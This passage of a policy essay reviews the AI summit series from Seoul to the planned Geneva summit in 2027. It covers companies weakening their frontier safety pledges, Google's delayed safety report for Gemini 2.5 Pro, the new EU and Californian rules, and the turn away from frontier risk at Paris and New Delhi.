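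Anthropic's competitors have given it little reason for confidence. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. These three companies and Anthropic are four of the six whose frameworks had contained all the core elements. The institute's index did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

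By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. Each made this conditional on the other leading developers, including those in China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The Seoul commitments included no such verification. Anthropic wrote in February that the dilemma of pausing alone had not yet arisen, so by its account no company had needed to honour the promise before the retreat began.

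### Google and the missing safety report

The clearest dispute about what companies did concerned a more modest promise, to report on safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that the model had come without a model card. Google published a short one 22 days after the release, according to TIME, and details of specific evaluations on 28 April. The evaluations showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

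In an open letter in August from the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI (2025) based the accusation on paragraph VIII, which concerns the involvement of outsiders. Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

In the spring, Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate" and that a fuller report would come with the final version. A Google manager said that the first release was "experimental" and that the company had already run its safety tests. In August, a spokesperson said that Google was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that the British institute was among the model's testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google admitted to TIME that the institute had received the model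 only after its release.

The "experimental" label is a poor excuse, because Google had offered the model to all its free users within days. Google does have a case on timing, since the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results and doesn't define deployment. Its position on outside testers is weaker. The April document mentioned external testers without naming them, and Google confirmed the institute's role only five months after the release. That doesn't satisfy any natural reading of paragraph VIII, though the harm was probably small.

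When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether Google had complied, the British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, did not say. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and welcomed Google's latest framework.

Like Google, OpenAI and xAI tested the limits of the commitments. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". This was defensible under the Seoul definition, since some of OpenAI's other models were stronger, but it also shows how much depends on how a company classifies its own models. xAI had still published no report on Grok 4 by late August, more than a month after its release. Stelling and colleagues found that Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework,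 and that the final version, published the month after the model's release, omitted those thresholds.

### From voluntary frameworks to law

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, concluded from the Gemini dispute that "voluntary commitments are just not working". The best reply is that the voluntary frameworks prepared the way for legally binding rules. Two sets of these rules matter most.

In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025, which commits it to a "Safety and Security Framework". The framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the company's models have not yet reached. It must also be "state-of-the-art", which means going "beyond best practice", according to a passage quoted in METR (2025). A speaker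 in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk explaining the rules, treated these frameworks as the companies' existing policies under another name.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

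These laws partly answer the criticism that the Seoul commitments could not be enforced. A Californian regulator can now penalise a developer for ignoring its own policy, which nobody could do under the Seoul text. The EU rules may also secure a framework from Mistral, which never published the one due under the Seoul commitments by the Paris summit. Mistral has signed the Code, so it has to give its framework to the EU's AI Office.

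It is much less clear that the Seoul commitments led to these laws. The laws resemble the Seoul text in their thresholds, safeguards and published policies. But METR's first comparison, in August 2024, found the same features in the three earliest policies, so legislators could have taken them directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary standards, including its own, informed the EU Code and both state laws. Williams and Freund likewise call the companies' frameworks a foundation for regulation, and neither account mentions Seoul.

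Seoul's more likely contribution was to make the idea look normal. Stelling and colleagues argue that once one company adopts a practice, others find it harder to claim it is unworkable. By the time the EU and California finished their rules, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published frameworks or drafts, and governments had endorsed the format at a summit. This probably weakened industry's objections. But the EU was working on its AI Act before the first summit, and California's rules mainly had to cover a few large developers, some of which already had policies. Similar laws would probably have passed without Seoul, though perhaps later or against more resistance.

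The laws also let companies decide much of what their frameworks contain. California requires a developer to describe its thresholds and follow its framework, but the developer chooses the thresholds. Anthropic now meets its statutory duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Two months later, it dropped the pause commitment from its main policy, which Stelling and colleagues had judged the more comprehensive of the two documents. This arrangement appears to let a company keep its most ambitious promises in a document that regulators don't enforce.

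## Paris and New Delhi: the turn from safety, the US position and the lack of binding rules

Companies were due to present the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul at the Paris summit in February 2025, and Yoshua Bengio's team had just finished the first full International AI Safety Report, but neither got much attention there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended, recalls in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the organisers put discussion of the report in a back room. Participants presented company frameworks at events they had hastily arranged in hotels around the city.

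### Frontier risk in the summit texts

The official texts changed too. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement and listed 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as having signed it. The signatories commend the first two summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "note" the companies' voluntary commitments, but say nothing of their own about frontier AI. The only specific risks they promise to keep addressing are risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation. Most of the statement concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and the public interest.

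The New Delhi Declaration a year later doesn't mention the earlier safety summits. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, one more country than the last press count. The endorsers recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures" in a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages.

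| Text | Frontier risk | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, leaders (2024) | Builds on Bletchley | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement (2025) | Not mentioned | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the 28 countries on the UK government's original Bletchley list, 22 signed in Paris and 26 in New Delhi, but the New Delhi text left out the risks of frontier AI, which had been the subject of the Bletchley summit.

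AI developers also made new promises in New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), companies will share anonymised insights into how people use their AI and improve the testing of models in different languages and contexts. Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organisers, explained beforehand in *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, that he wanted the usage data so that governments could plan training for workers.

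The new commitments would provide useful information, and tests in more languages may expose safeguards that work well only in English. But they are much less demanding than the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks a company can't contain. Anthropic was already publishing usage data of the kind Singh had in mind. IAPS calls the new commitments a retreat, and they are less ambitious. The practical loss was smaller, because several companies had never published the frameworks they promised in Seoul.

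### The US position

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Supporters welcomed the speech as a correction. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, praised him for rejecting Europe's precautionary approach to regulation.

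The United States then refused to sign the Paris statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions wide speculation that the statement's language on diversity and inclusion was part of the reason. He also cites a report in The Times that Washington had wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement omits existential risk, but it refers to UN resolutions and contains a passage on AI and the environment.

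That makes it hard to blame Washington alone for the silence on frontier risk. The French organisers conceded this point but not the others, and may not have seen it as a concession. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction".

The American message in New Delhi was just as blunt, but the outcome was different. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He welcomed the series' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but suspected that the change was largely cosmetic. He accused the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on speculative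 risks protects incumbent firms and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He proposed instead that countries build on American chips and models, and announced financing and technical help for those that did.

The United States nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests that the administration may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation even while it opposes international rules and new governing bodies. In support, it cites Kratsios's remark that regulatory frameworks are necessary for public trust. But he was talking about American law, so the remark is weak evidence of his attitude to international cooperation.

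A simpler explanation for the US endorsement is that the declaration suited a government trying to sell American technology. It promotes the wide adoption of AI, respects "national sovereignty" and leaves security largely to industry. The endorsement shows that the US will still sign a multilateral text on AI, which was in doubt after Paris, but it is weak evidence that the US would sign one about frontier risk.

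American policy shifted later in 2026, most clearly at home. Neither Vance nor Kratsios had treated dangerous capabilities as a real problem in their summit speeches. The administration now did, with voluntary hacking tests and a reported, short-lived demand to see new models before Britain's testers. Both steps are still compatible with rejecting global governance, since they concern what Washington itself gets to test and when.

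### Britain and China

Britain, which had founded the series, also refused to sign in Paris. It complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. A government spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States, telling reporters, "This is not about the U.S." (Newsday, 2025). Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), thought the refusal could be a sign that Britain was willing to defend Bletchley's legacy.

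Britain's later conduct makes that reading harder to accept. A year later, it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains even less on global governance and nothing on national security. By the standard it applied in Paris, Britain should have refused again. One difference is that the United States signed this time. That doesn't prove the spokesman wrong, since a second refusal would have offended India and left Britain isolated, but the reasons Britain gave in Paris can't have been the only ones.

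China has been steadier, missing only from the leaders' text in Seoul. It launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit, where Chinese experts called for cooperation on AI risk. Its delegation to New Delhi was smaller and led by a vice minister, Chen Jiachang, who largely repeated earlier positions on global governance. IAPS notes that the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, so the low profile may mean little.

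None of these texts sets limits, so China's willingness to sign them does not prove that it would accept any. But after Paris, the claim that Beijing was the main obstacle to a common statement was no longer true.

### A lost forum or a fairer agenda

People who valued Bletchley for its focus on frontier risk saw Paris as a disaster. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, called the omission of catastrophic risk from the draft statement "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer published that draft the week before the summit and found the final version identical. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". He added that the harms AI already causes were hardly discussed either, which suggests that Paris did not simply shift attention from future risks to present ones.

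New Delhi prompted a different worry, that the summit covered too many topics. The organisers divided the subject among seven working groups, known as chakras, and safety was one topic among many. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer that a good consultant would have advised the organisers to push one thing, "maybe two".

Singh rejected the complaint. He said that the safety of frontier models remained "on the table", and that the working group on trusted AI would produce a shared collection of testing tools and a "global governance framework for AI". Only the tools appear in the declaration. He also argued that the conversation had moved on because, in the two years since Bletchley, "the worst has not come true". That was a poor reason to drop the subject even then, since the first summit was meant to prompt action before the worst happened.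 Two months later, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability.

A better defence of the New Delhi summit is that most of the world has other priorities. Few governments can influence how American or Chinese companies train a frontier model, but many worry that they won't have access to AI or that the systems they get won't work in their languages. In *India AI Impact Summit: A Middle-Power Model for Global Governance* (2026), Sangeeta Mahapatra of the German research institute GIGA describes India's proposition as inclusion through infrastructure. States that can't outspend big technology firms can still give their own start-ups computing power, data and compact models. Her examples include Bhashini, a public translation service, and Adalat AI, which transcribes court proceedings.

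Some safety advocates accept part of this criticism. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a nonprofit, called the field's failure to involve the Global South "a flaw". Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, planned to use the summit to launch an AI safety research network for Global South countries.

Inclusion did not necessarily require silence on frontier risk. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which addressed frontier risk and also welcomed help for developing countries to build up their own AI.

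Investment is a more likely reason for the change. President Macron announced €109 billion of private AI investment in France at the Paris summit, and India announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges at the New Delhi summit. Sinha (2026) argues in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that both hosts ran the summits as trade events, mainly to attract private money. They succeeded by that measure, but governments and companies have reason to save announcements for a summit, so it is unclear how much of the money the events attracted.

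If Sinha is right, the turn from safety did not bring more fairness, and the communities that New Delhi claimed to serve also lost out. He cites an analysis by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, which found that despite talk of "democratisation", the programme gave no more space to rights, privacy or the distribution of AI's benefits. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, make more specific criticisms. The summit recorded 600,000 participants and, unlike its predecessors, was not by invitation only. But its dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day that technology chief executives attended. Mahapatra, who is much more favourable to the summit, also found civil society less prominent than government and industry, and noticed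 little discussion of worker protection.

### Whether a better format would have helped

Velasco and colleagues saw part of the problem coming. In their memo, published shortly before the Paris summit, they warned that France's wider scope could entangle the series in broad social disputes and that later hosts might lack the early ones' expertise in AI safety. They proposed two tracks:

- **Track 1** would deal with the governance of advanced AI. It would consist of countries that meet set criteria, such as having leading developers or experts, together with the main AI companies.
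- **Track 2** would be open to many more countries and would cover the use of AI in the public interest, with an agenda set by the host.

A small permanent team would keep records and track earlier promises. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate their agendas, and officials would meet between summits. Explaining the smaller track, Lucia Velasco told Transformer that an AI superpower has no incentive to discuss national security matters with a country that is far from developing such systems.

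By July 2026 little of this had happened. In an update to the memo, Velasco and colleagues found that each host still drove the agenda and that the series had only an ad hoc secretariat. One improvement was that governments had named hosts through 2028, which gives them time to plan together.

The proposed permanent team, with a list of Seoul promises, could have pressed France to put the companies' frameworks on the main programme, or at least made their absence more embarrassing. But the memo would leave each host with final authority over its summit's results, so France could still have written much the same statement. Choosing Track 1 members by their AI capabilities would also guarantee the United States a seat, whatever its government thought of the track's purpose.

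Chatham House concludes instead that the summits have become too crowded for serious negotiation. It recommends smaller expert or regional meetings to develop and build trust in solutions that larger gatherings can then spread. It also says that no global agreement is possible without Washington and Beijing, and calls a treaty "a distant dream". Even without such an agreement, smaller meetings can prepare technical standards and plans for a crisis, when governments may be readier to act. Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise recommended a separate process on security risks instead of steering the Indian summit back to Bletchley's aims. He thought the United States might accept this process more easily because it would regulate less of the economy.

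The record only partly supports the argument about size. The Seoul summit, where just ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, produced more specific company promises than either of its larger successors, but its declaration was no more binding than theirs.

The summits produced no treaty, but binding rules between states were never really the aim. The Bletchley Declaration left policy to each country, and participants there put off the question of binding rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh lists the original ambitions as firmer science, a place for companies to present and improve their safety frameworks, and progress towards cooperation across borders. Sinha recalls that others hoped the series would come to resemble the UN climate conferences, with negotiations that build on each other, and Campos and Touzet write that France presented its own summit in those terms.

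Governments have negotiated binding rules on AI outside the summits. Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, describes a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that he negotiated among 55 countries at the Council of Europe. The Council has permanent staff and long experience of writing treaties, which the summits lack. But its convention sets general principles, whereas a treaty on frontier models would have to constrain the two countries that lead in building them. The Trump administration rejected global governance outright, so no change of format could have produced such a treaty in Paris or New Delhi. The politics were more favourable in 2023 and 2024, but even then the governments that cared most about frontier risk chose voluntary commitments.

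Keeping a weak forum going may still have some value. An unnamed governance expert told Transformer that if something bad happens around 2029 and governments agree to act, they will be grateful to have a summit series already running.

### What Switzerland has announced

The theme of the Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Safety has returned to the official language, but it refers to how people use AI, and the announcement doesn't mention frontier models. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the intended results as partnerships and initiatives.

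Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will shape the summit's direction and recruit senior participants. Her background may suit a summit meant to bring scientists and governments together, since CERN is one of the few places where rival states have long shared advanced research. The government plans to spend almost 6 million francs on organising the summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

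The Swiss minister Albert Rösti said in July that Switzerland would press for developing countries to participate and for closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He was speaking at the first meeting of the UN Global Dialogue, the forum Kratsios had criticised, and said that governance had to be operational. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

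Others are trying to influence the agenda while it is still open. Companies, researchers, civil society groups and governments can take part in a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva. At a workshop described in the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, participants from five regions discussed how to fund wider attendance and what would hold governments and companies to their commitments. Alanoca and Okolo want help with visas, and also with costs because Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities. In the column *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Andrey (2026), a member of the Swiss parliament, insists that the summit must end with more than a nice group photo. The Swiss government says it has kept its plans flexible to allow for new developments in AI, so frontier risk could return to the agenda before June.
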